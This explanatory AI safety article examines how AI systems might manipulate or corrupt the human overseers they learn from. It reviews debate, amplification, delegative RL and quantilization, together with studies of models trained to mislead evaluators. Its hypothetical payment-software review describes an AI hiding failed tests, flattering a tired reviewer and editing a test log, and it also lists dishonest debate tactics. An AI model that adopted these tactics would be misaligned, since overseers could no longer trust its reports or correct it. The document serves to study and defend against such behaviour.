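# How an AI system can manipulate or corrupt the human overseer it learns from

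## Learning from a trusted overseer: four schemes and their guarantees

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person whose judgments, answers or actions an AI system learns from. Several schemes for building safe AI rely on an overseer to judge the system's arguments, answer its questions, or take over when an action might be dangerous. But the overseer reads what the system writes and lives in the world it acts on, so the system's outputs can change what the overseer believes, approves of or wants. Some of this influence is welcome, as when a clear explanation changes the overseer's mind. Manipulation is, roughly, when an output wins approval without improving the overseer's understanding of the matter. Corruption is when an output leaves the overseer in a condition where their responses no longer provide the information the scheme relies on.

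Researchers proposed four such schemes between 2015 and 2019: debate, iterated amplification, delegative reinforcement learning and quantilization. Each uses the overseer differently and guarantees good behaviour only if the overseer meets certain conditions.

### Why a learner needs a person

The simplest way to train a system without human feedback is to write a program that computes a score and let the system maximize it. This works for Go, where a program can count the points. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that most useful tasks have no such program. Designers then write an approximation, which leaves things out. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists some of the results. A system that played the boat-racing game Coastrunners for points kept circling a single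 boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

A person can supply what the written goal omits by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it. But some tasks are too large for anyone to demonstrate or judge. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. People could judge an economic policy by economic growth several years later, but a system would learn very slowly from such delayed feedback. Debate and amplification are meant to extend a person's judgment to such tasks.

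The other reason for involving a person is that some mistakes are permanent. Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees try everything, assuming that good behaviour later makes up for bad behaviour now. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Someone who can already do the job knows which mistakes to avoid. Much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to express mathematically, so Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, prefers to keep the person available while the system learns.

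### The four schemes

**Debate.** In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) have two AI systems state answers to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point they can settle, rather than survey every destination. Because the game is zero-sum, each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

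**Iterated amplification.** A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant. Someone deciding whether to buy an old house might ask one copy what the roof will cost to repair, another how long the commute takes and a third what similar houses sold for, and then combine the answers. Training teaches the assistant to produce, alone and in one step, the answer that the person and the copies reached together. The person then tackles harder questions with copies of the improved assistant, and the cycle repeats. At first the assistant answers at random and the person does all the work; later the person mostly coordinates. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the idealized end point as an enormous tree of humans consulting one another. The only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines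 the answers. Christiano and colleagues tested the training process on five toy computational tasks, but with a hand-coded algorithm in the person's place. Their success shows that the cycle can be stable, but not how a real person copes with what the copies send back.

In **delegative reinforcement learning**, Kosoy's scheme, the learner either acts directly or lets an advisor take the next action. The advisor's action has the same effect as if the learner had taken it, and the learner observes the action and what follows. The learner is like an autonomous car that decides when to hand control to a human backup driver. The car hands over control at an unfamiliar junction, records what the driver does, and needs the driver less often as it gains experience.

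**Quantilization.** Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system that deliberately stops short of the best action it can find. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a system designed to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer for this task would start from a base distribution, such as the trades human traders might make, weighted by their likelihood. It would rank those trades by expected profit and pick at random from the top tenth. The overseer contributes through the base distribution, which is a record or model of how people behave, and does not have to answer or judge anything while the system runs.

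### Assumptions in, conclusion out

A guarantee is a statement, proved or at least argued for, that a scheme behaves well if stated assumptions hold. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a status report on an AI safety research programme that aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, explains that a proof reduces the question of whether a system is safe to whether the assumptions are true. A proof therefore does not give absolute confidence, just as a provably secure login protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday.

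Quantilization is the simplest example of how a guarantee combines a proof with an assumption about people. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution can choose any given action at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. If one in a thousand of the trades human traders would make is disastrous, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that uses those trades as its base distribution makes a disastrous trade at most once in a hundred. The bound follows from arithmetic, but the figure of one in a thousand is an empirical claim about human traders. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from.

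Debate has the same structure, though its mathematics is harder. Theorists replace the judge with a computational procedure that answers small questions, and prove that honest play wins under suitable rules. The protocols have improved considerably since 2018, but they still depend on the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees for a class of sufficiently stable problems, and proves that it is optimal for each problem unless we assume more about the structure of the human judgments.

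### Regret, traps and two buttons

Delegative reinforcement learning states its guarantee in terms of regret, the gap between the value a learner obtains and the value it would have obtained had it known its environment from the start. For example, a newcomer choosing between two restaurants tries both, wastes some evenings at the worse one, and settles on the better one. Total regret stops growing, or grows slowly, so the average regret per evening shrinks towards zero, which is what theorists usually mean when they say that an algorithm learns.

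An example adapted from Kosoy has a box with two buttons, A and B. Each press of A pays one coin, but pressing B switches the box off for good. The switched-off box is a trap, meaning a situation that nobody can undo and that permanently lowers the value the learner can reach. Someone who knows what the buttons do collects *T* coins in *T* rounds, while a learner that presses B first collects nothing and has a regret of *T*.

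B is the fatal button on this box, but there might equally be a second box, identical except that A is fatal. Suppose a learner with no further information presses A first with probability *p*. Its expected regret is at least (1 − *p*)*T* on the first box and at least *pT* on the second. Whatever the value of *p*, one of these is at least half of *T*. No strategy can avoid this, because the only way to tell the boxes apart is to press a button, which may be fatal. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

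Some theorists avoid the difficulty by comparing the learner only with the best it could do from its current state. Plaut and colleagues note that a learner stuck in Hell then counts as a success, since every action there is equally useless. A good score therefore doesn't show that the learner has avoided disaster. Kosoy adds that algorithms built to do well on this measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

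A better solution is for the learner to delegate the first press to an advisor. If the advisor never enters a trap and it presses A, then A is safe, and the learner can press it alone from then on. Kosoy's theorem generalizes this step to environments with finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about how they work. It assumes that the advisor takes only safe actions and takes the best action with at least some small probability. Under these assumptions, total regret and the number of delegations both grow more slowly than the length of the task.

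Suppose, though, that something earlier in the interaction has misled the advisor about the buttons. The learner delegates, the advisor presses B, and that press switches off the box. The proof is still valid, but the advisor no longer meets its assumptions. Related work often rules this case out at the start. For example, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives its human helper a fixed policy, so nothing the learner does can change how the helper responds to a given situation. Kosoy has gone further than most. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), results she left out of her paper for space show that, under certain assumptions, the learner never tampers with its own source of advice.

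### Influence without intent

A system can learn to mislead its overseer without setting out to deceive. During training, the system produces varied outputs, the overseer scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for the score. Suppose the overseer approves 80% of correct answers to some kind of question, and 90% of wrong answers that sound confident and cite a plausible source. Training then pushes the system towards confident wrong answers, even if no person or machine wants to mislead the overseer. Planning has the same effect more directly. A system that predicts the overseer's reaction to each possible output, and picks the one with the highest predicted approval, will choose a manipulative output whenever it predicts that manipulation will earn the most approval. Christiano and colleagues anticipated this in 2018 with the example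 of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and which a system might raise by manipulating users into giving high ratings.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) supports this argument with experiments. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest, so an auditor who sampled ordinary conversations would probably have found little wrong. Because the users were simulated, the result is evidence about what training selects for, not about how easily real people are manipulated.

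*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests the cause more directly, and with human evaluators. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model on human approval.) The researchers compared training on an imperfect reward with training on a reward that depended only on whether an answer or a program was correct. Under the accurate reward, correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong work rose much less than under the imperfect reward. On the question-answering task, the explanations became unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. These results are good evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than the models' general fluency, produced the misleading outputs. However, the remedy requires knowing the right answers in advance, so it can't be used where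 overseers matter most, on problems whose answers nobody knows.

The four schemes expose their overseers to this pressure in different degrees:

- Debate trains directly on the judge's verdict, so anything that sways a judge pays, unless the opponent can expose it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for systems that exploit the prior beliefs and biases of the person deciding.
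- Amplification by pure imitation gives the assistant no reward for pleasing anyone. Christiano and colleagues suspect, however, that many important applications would instead learn a reward from the person and the copies and train the assistant to maximize it, and then the pressure returns.
- In delegative reinforcement learning the learner plans over the consequences of its actions, and the advisor's state of mind may be one of them.
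- Quantilization caps the pressure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the intuition behind such limits, which is that a system has to search harder to find a way of cheating its reward than to find the behaviour its designers wanted. It also expects weaker optimization to cost too much performance to be worthwhile.

Small-scale tests may not show how serious the pressure is. *Embedded Agency* warns that adversarial behaviour arising from a system's own optimization does not appear until the optimization is powerful enough.

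### Three routes to the overseer

The most visible way for an AI to manipulate its overseer is through arguments, and even true arguments can steer the overseer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that a correct verdict usually leaves a debater free to choose which correct claims to present and how to frame and order them. In their mathematical model, a debater can shade its reports by amounts too small to affect who wins, and the amount of information this passes to the judge about an unrelated matter can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They show that this way of passing information exists under one debate protocol, but their model does not measure its effect on a human judge.

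A system can also influence its overseer through the questions it asks, because it chooses what to ask, when, and in which words. This influence is less obvious because asking for help looks deferential. The holiday traveller may honestly answer "Bali" to a question about weather and "Alaska" to one about passports, so the system partly determines the answer by choosing the question. A learner that decides when to hand over control can have a similar influence, since it also decides which situations the advisor faces.

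The slowest route is a gradual change in what the overseer wants. If a travel assistant keeps suggesting beach resorts, its client may come to prefer beaches after some years, even though no suggestion was false and every rating the client gave was sincere. But regret can only be measured against a fixed standard of value, and here whether the assistant did well depends on whether we use the client's earlier or later preferences.

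## What counts as manipulating or corrupting an overseer

Manipulation has no agreed definition, and the rival definitions disagree about situations that an overseer is likely to meet. Suppose an AI system has written payment software for a bank, and a human reviewer has to approve or reject it. Here are five ways the review might go:

- *Selected tests.* The software passed nine tests and failed three. The system shows the reviewer only the nine passes. Everything it shows her is true.
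- *Flattery.* It is late on a Friday and the reviewer is tired. The system remarks that someone with her experience will see at once that the code is sound, and she approves it without reading it.
- *The lesson.* The reviewer is about to reject the software because it sometimes sends the same payment request twice. The system explains that every request carries a unique number and that the bank ignores a number it has already seen. She confirms this in the code and rightly approves.
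- *The long proof.* The system supplies a 200-page proof that the software never loses a payment. The proof is correct, but the reviewer can't follow it. She approves because it looks thorough.
- *The edited log.* The system changes the test log so that the three failures appear as passes. The reviewer reads the log carefully and reasons faultlessly from it.

Most people would call the selected tests, the flattery and the edited log manipulative, but not the lesson. The long proof is harder to classify. Nothing in it is false or hidden, so "manipulation" seems the wrong word, but the reviewer would have approved an incorrect proof of the same length just as readily.

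### From influence to tampering

Influence is any effect of the system's outputs on the overseer's beliefs, preferences or judgments, so all five cases involve it. Persuasion is influence that works by communicating with someone to change their mind. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) sorts persuasion into narrower kinds. Rational persuasion is open and appeals to evidence and sound argument, as the lesson does. Manipulation is covert and exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Deception is manipulation that works by producing a false belief. Strategic deception is deception used selectively, when rewards or instructions favour it.

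The edited log is a clear case of deception. Flattery isn't always deceptive, because the reviewer may have the experience that the system credits her with. Traditional definitions of human deception also require the deceiver to intend to cause the false belief and to know or believe that it is false. Thormann (2026) notes that researchers often define AI deception by behaviour alone because they disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions. He thinks such definitions have serious shortcomings.

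Tampering with the feedback channel means altering the records that pass between the overseer and the learner. The system could edit the log before it reaches the reviewer, or let her read the true log and then record her rejection as an approval. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a broader definition of feedback tampering that includes manipulating the user into giving favourable feedback.

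The narrower sense is useful because the remedies differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, retells a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow about a man who fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. A police officer believes him and brings him in. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. A reviewer who is given an edited log is deceived like the officer, and more suspicion might have helped. If the system instead records a reviewer's rejection as an approval, she is in the psychiatrist's position, and improving her judgment would change nothing because it is already right.

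Corruption is a condition of the overseer, whereas manipulation is a kind of influence that can cause it. Honest questions can also corrupt an overseer if there are so many that the overseer becomes too tired to think clearly.

### Reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three groups. One group treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine them, but none of the five cases. A looser reading counts any non-rational influence, which includes flattery but also dressing well for an interview and graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs. Even the looser reading excludes the edited log, because the reviewer's reasoning is fully engaged.

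Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer an influential variant that defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily notice. Much recent work on AI follows them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. Defining manipulation as hidden influence covers the selected tests and the edited log, but it can miss nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice. A reviewer can also notice a compliment and still be too tired to resist it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

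A second group treats manipulation as trickery, which leads someone into a faulty mental state such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or misplaced attention. The selected tests misdirect the reviewer's attention, and the edited log gives her a false belief. Charm is a standard counterexample to this view, and truthful flattery is a form of charm. In the long proof case, the reviewer holds a true belief for a poor reason, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as faulty. Some count a mental state as faulty only if the influencer considers it faulty, a test that is hard to apply to a machine whose beliefs are in dispute.

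The remaining group emphasizes pressure that falls short of coercion, such as sulking or emotional blackmail. Only the flattery comes close to this, if the reviewer would feel awkward disappointing a system that has just praised her. Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as one of several forms of manipulation. Rudinow combined the ideas and defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition gives the expected answer in every case except the long proof, where it is unclear whether the system plays on the reviewer's inability to check, but it doesn't explain what deception and playing on weakness have in common. In 2025, Robert Noggle answered that both work by inducing a mistake.

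Other philosophers doubt that any definition will succeed. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether it is a problem. This is good advice for designers of oversight because different problems need different remedies. For example, a rest break would help an overseer resist flattery but would do nothing about an edited log.

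### Definitions written for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They describe problems with each axis and do not combine the four into a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour when that behaviour increases its reward in training. In a causal diagram, a path then runs from the system's actions, through the person, to its reward. A system trained on the reviewer's approval has an incentive for anything that raises it, including the lesson.

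*Intent* means that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. If a system predicts how the reviewer will react to each possible message and sends the most effective one, it acts with intent whether that message teaches the reviewer something or flatters them. But a system that picked up flattery as a habit in training, and makes no such predictions, may flatter without intent.

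*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about an influence is persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. Neither description fits a tired reviewer who notices the system's flattery and gives in to it.

Judging whether an AI has harmed its overseer requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People change their minds even without an AI, so their original views are a poor baseline, and choosing any other baseline requires a debatable judgment about which changes are good.

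If manipulation requires all four, selecting the tests isn't manipulation when approval does no harm, for instance because the three failures concern a feature the bank never uses. But the reviewer would have approved even if the failures had been serious, so the bank can learn nothing from her approval.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) drops the requirement of intent. It says a system manipulates a person when the person's response benefits the system and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. The paper concedes that this definition may be too broad. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) objects that a very trustworthy system might also "bypass" deliberation, because people would take its word.

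Tarsney judges influence by its effect on a person's choices rather than by how it works. He counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice away from the one they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think. He does not assume that they reason well, which keeps the standard close to testable and avoids letting developers decide what people ought to believe. Under a standard based on the correct belief, a system could hide evidence of vaccine side effects to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, and this would not count as manipulation.

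Tarsney's definition covers misleading truths and does not require a theory of machine minds, but it has two weaknesses as a standard for oversight. It does not count flattery that pushes a reviewer to approve code she never read, if she would have endorsed the approval anyway. It also does not count the system editing the log in a way that destroys the true version, because the failures are then no longer part of the available information, and even a reviewer with unlimited time would endorse the approval.

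The table applies each definition to a system that predicts the reviewer's reactions and uses those predictions to choose its outputs. The table includes the most cautious option that Carroll and colleagues discuss, which is to count all intentional influence as manipulation.

| Is it manipulation? | Selected tests | Flattery | Lesson | Long proof | Edited log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-rational influence | no | yes | no | arguably | no |
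| Hidden influence | yes | not if she notices | no | no | yes |
| Trickery | yes | not if the praise is true | no | disputed | yes |
| Pressure | no | arguably | no | no | no |
| Deception or playing on a weakness | yes | yes | no | disputed | yes |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm together | only if harmful | not if she notices | no | no | only if harmful |
| Benefit to the system, plus bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure | yes | yes | no | arguably | yes |
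| Away from the semi-ideal choice | only if the full results would change her choice | only if reading the code would change her choice | no | no | not if the true log is gone |
| All intentional influence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### When the overseer's answers stop carrying information

A guarantee depends on whether the reviewer's verdict still distinguishes good software from bad, not on whether an influence counts as "manipulation". One way to check is to replay each case with faulty software and see whether her verdict changes. In the lesson it does, because she would see in the code if the requests carried no unique numbers. With the selected tests, the flattery and the edited log, she approves either way. She also approves either way with the long proof, since a proof with an error on page 140 would look the same to her. So her verdict on the proof carries no information,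 even though it is correct and arguably nobody has manipulated her.

Experimenters can run this test by planting faults. An overseer in real use can't, because they don't know which software is faulty.

Some corruption affects only one verdict. If a system edits a log and someone restores the true version, the reviewer judges as well as she did before. But after a year of edited logs she may trust the system's logs and stop running her own checks, and her later verdicts suffer even if the editing stops. Formal models of delegative reinforcement learning represent an unreliable advisor with "corrupt states". The distinction between temporary and lasting corruption matters because a scheme can often outvote an occasional bad verdict by asking again or asking someone else, but asking the same person again doesn't help once their judgment has changed permanently. Carroll and colleagues point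 out that systems which optimize over many steps have more room for lasting influence; a recommender system, for example, can't make a user addicted in a single step.

Corrupted beliefs are also easier to repair than corrupted preferences. A reviewer who falsely believes that the software passed every test will change her mind when she sees the failures. But if months of working with the system have convinced her that speed is worth a few lost payments, showing her the failures won't restore her old verdict, because she already knows about them and weighs them differently.

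Some evidence suggests that conversation with an AI can cause lasting changes of this kind. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot pushed towards stricter moral judgments in one condition and more lenient ones in another, with a third condition as a control. The shifts were still present 14 days later. The paper suggests that influence by AI may last longer than ordinary persuasion by people, but the experiment cannot show this because it did not include human persuaders for comparison. A shift in values also does not show that something went wrong. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate permissible preference change from preference manipulation, and any scheme to prevent only manipulation needs a way to distinguish the two.

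### Forbidding influence or permitting it

Researchers use the word *corrigible* for a system that helps its users and leaves them in control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". The difficulty is in the word "inappropriately", and it can be set out in five steps:

1. The overseer cannot yet judge the system's work unaided. Otherwise nobody would need debate or amplification.
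2. To judge it well, the overseer has to learn something from the system, and some of what they learn will reverse their verdict.
3. A rule against changing the overseer's mind therefore forbids the lesson along with the flattery.
4. A rule against changing it for the worse needs a standard that separates bad changes from good ones.
5. The overseer may be unable to apply that standard, because they lack the understanding to spot a bad argument, or because the influence has already altered their judgment.

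The third step is hard to deny. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it ignored that incentive. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers a milder rule, which penalizes the AI for any difference between what a person wants and what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. He objects that even plain facts can change what people want.

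Stuart Armstrong, in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), illustrates the last two steps with a valet to an ageing billionaire who is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him decide. The valet could change who inherits by putting certain photographs on top, without lying. A representative selection seems better, but it is unclear what it should represent. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some coaxing. It is unclear whether coaxing him would help him or manipulate him. Armstrong concludes that to answer such questions in general, a system would need to work out the person's true values, and that it could then act on those values directly. He allows that the system might need only a range of acceptable outcomes, but thinks most of the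 difficulty lies in finding that range.

Byrnes suspects that manipulation is not a precise concept. In his view, people call a choice manipulated when its causes seem to trace back to someone else's free will rather than the chooser's own. The better an AI can predict people, the less useful this distinction is to it, because it can trace every choice to causes outside the chooser. His argument is a reason to doubt that a capable AI would keep the everyday concept. It matters less for the narrower question of whether a reviewer's verdict still reflects the quality of the software, because that question does not depend on free will.

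Most attempts to escape the dilemma target the fifth step, and look for a standard that an overseer can apply.

**Later endorsement.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as leading people to beliefs that they "authentically endorse". One test is therefore to ask the overseer afterwards. A reviewer who gave an approval on Friday may well regret it on Monday, once rested. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses such regret to classify real conversations. It counts a user's later complaint that the AI talked them into a moral position as a sign of distorted values, provided the user connects the regret to the AI. This avoids false alarms, but it misses influence that succeeds completely. The reviewer who never discovers the edited log has nothing to regret, and a person whose preferences have changed will judge the change by their new preferences. Carroll and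 colleagues suggest also asking people beforehand how they would like to change. That helps with foreseeable changes, such as spending more time on social media, but it would not have helped with the reviewer's lesson, because she had no idea beforehand that she was missing a concept.

**Process standards.** Another option is to judge how the influence works and ignore where the overseer ends up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason. Armstrong finds it plausible that a system could learn from examples to avoid threats, tricks and emotional abuse. But he thinks this would be pointless if the system could convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation.

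Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, replied to Armstrong that we can ask the system what it is trying to achieve. If it answers that it wants the user to believe a certain claim, the user can object, and a corrigible system will stop. To hide its aim, the system would have to keep its lies consistent, and further questions might expose them. Armstrong answered that a system can also mislead by telling the truth. For example, the valet could say that he is helping his employer write his will as well as possible. Another commenter raised a harder case, in which the system is entirely honest but overrates certain kinds of moral argument and presents them very clearly. Questioning it would uncover nothing wrong, and the user would end up with a mistaken view. Requiring the system to be indifferent to what the overseer concludes would remove the motive to manipulate. Byrnes objects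 that it would also remove the motive to teach, since a good explainer notices confusion and works to clear it up.

**Hearing both sides.** The overseer might instead trust only conclusions that survive an opponent's reply. Tarsney proposes a method related to debate, in which separate "defensive" AI systems add missing context to AI-generated statements. He acknowledges that this relies on people responding reasonably, or at least not disastrously, when they hear both sides. The approach suits the selected tests, where an opponent who knows about the three failures only has to mention them. It doesn't help with the edited log if both sides read the same log. With the long proof, an opponent can claim that page 140 contains an error, but the reviewer still can't tell whether it does.

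## Why a misleading argument can win a debate

Irving and colleagues expect a debate about a long proof to reach a point that the judge can settle, even if she can't follow the whole proof. In their example, one debater, Alice, claims that the first mistake in a very long proof is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Her opponent, Bob, replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and the two narrow their dispute to a single inference. Even a judge who has never heard of a "forgetful functor" can see whether a conclusion about one follows from premises that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues leave open whether real people do this well enough for the honest debater to win.

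### The argument for debate

The case for debate needs five premises:

1. The judge names one winner, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead. But nobody can yet define honesty well enough to score it, and two debaters with a shared reward could settle on the same lie.
2. Exposing a single flaw in the other side's argument is enough to win, even if the rest of that argument is sound.
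3. The debaters are about equally able, so neither can tell lies that the other is too weak to answer. Designers can arrange this by having one model play both sides.
4. Lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep inventing facts to protect the original falsehood.
5. The judge recognizes a successful refutation.

If all five hold, a debater does best by telling the truth. The rules don't force anyone to lie, since the debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one.

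Irving and colleagues support the claim about lying with a game in which the debaters see a photograph and the judge does not. The photograph shows a cat, and the liar says it shows a dog. The honest debater points to a small rectangle and says it contains the cat's green eye. The liar calls it a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that there should then be more green above or below it. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and the honest debater reveals that pixel to the judge. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game. However, they played it only informally, and most questions that people care about can't be settled by checking a single fact like the colour of a pixel.

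### A theorem about perfect judges

Irving and colleagues also offer a mathematical result, in which they replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, it stays fast as questions get longer). On its own, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If Alice may propose a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. If Bob may reply, the debate can settle whether Alice has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob says back. Each further turn extends the range of questions, and when the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

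The proof uses an existing theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a game in which two players alternate moves and a fast algorithm scores the result. The debaters play that game, and the side with the right answer always has a winning reply.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are eight primes up to 20, but Alice says there are nine.

1. Alice has to divide her nine between the two halves of the range. She says there are five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob challenges the five.
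2. Alice says there are three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. Bob challenges the two.
3. Alice says there is one from 6 to 8 and one from 9 to 10. Bob challenges the last claim.
4. Alice has to name the prime, and names 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

The judge has added three pairs of small numbers and tested one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about a billion numbers takes about thirty. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, if a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

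The 2018 theorem generously assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. In the debate about primes, Bob wins only because the judge knows that 9 isn't prime. If the judge thinks it is, Alice wins even though Bob has played perfectly, and training rewards her for claiming nine primes. Because the judge reads so little, one mistake can decide the debate.

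Irving and colleagues recognize that a misleading argument can win a debate. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. If one debater opens with a popular falsehood, the other's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues think that if judges are good enough, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve, but they don't know whether people are good enough. They suggest training judges, giving better judges more weight, and taking majority votes. A majority vote cancels mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but not a prejudice that most judges share. In a study of 369 human judges, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) found that rhetoric aimed at common biases moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it,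 whether or not that side was right.

### Tricks that human debaters found

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019 with people in every role. The questions were short, confusing physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The early debates, in which the two sides exchanged messages, didn't work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

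Dishonest debaters often got away with evading questions. When an opponent asked one whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the debater asked what that meant and then raised a new question. The team therefore gave the debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters make a few short claims and object to each other's. One disputed objection becomes the only topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater could still stall by repeatedly returning to the same question, so a later version of the rules deducts part of a debater's score for choosing the topic.

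Another trick is to make only true claims that together suggest something false, as with the selected tests. The structured format makes this trick harder to answer, because the honest debater has to attack one claim and none of them is false. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a fix, which is to add a question to every round about which answer is better given these claims. The honest debater can move the debate to that question and explain why the claims mislead.

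Shifting definitions were harder to counter. Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10: three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the second range does contain two primes, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, she hasn't counted anything twice, but the second range contains only one prime. She can choose whichever meaning suits Bob's objection. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it. An honest debater could try to explain the switch, but often failed with only 250 characters and a judge who was new to the concepts.

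The fix for this is *cross-examination*. The system saves a copy of Alice when she makes a statement, and Bob can question the copy later. He asks it whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy has no information about which part of the argument Bob will attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If copies of Alice answer consistently, Bob attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If they contradict one another, he shows the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy is easy with an AI system. For human debaters, the team proposed using a teammate who left the room before the debate continued.

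In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The copies' answers commit Alice to every detail of an argument too long for anyone to write out.

The debate rules also had to discourage overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead use a scoring rule under which the dishonest debater gains a little in those 98 cases and loses heavily in the other two.

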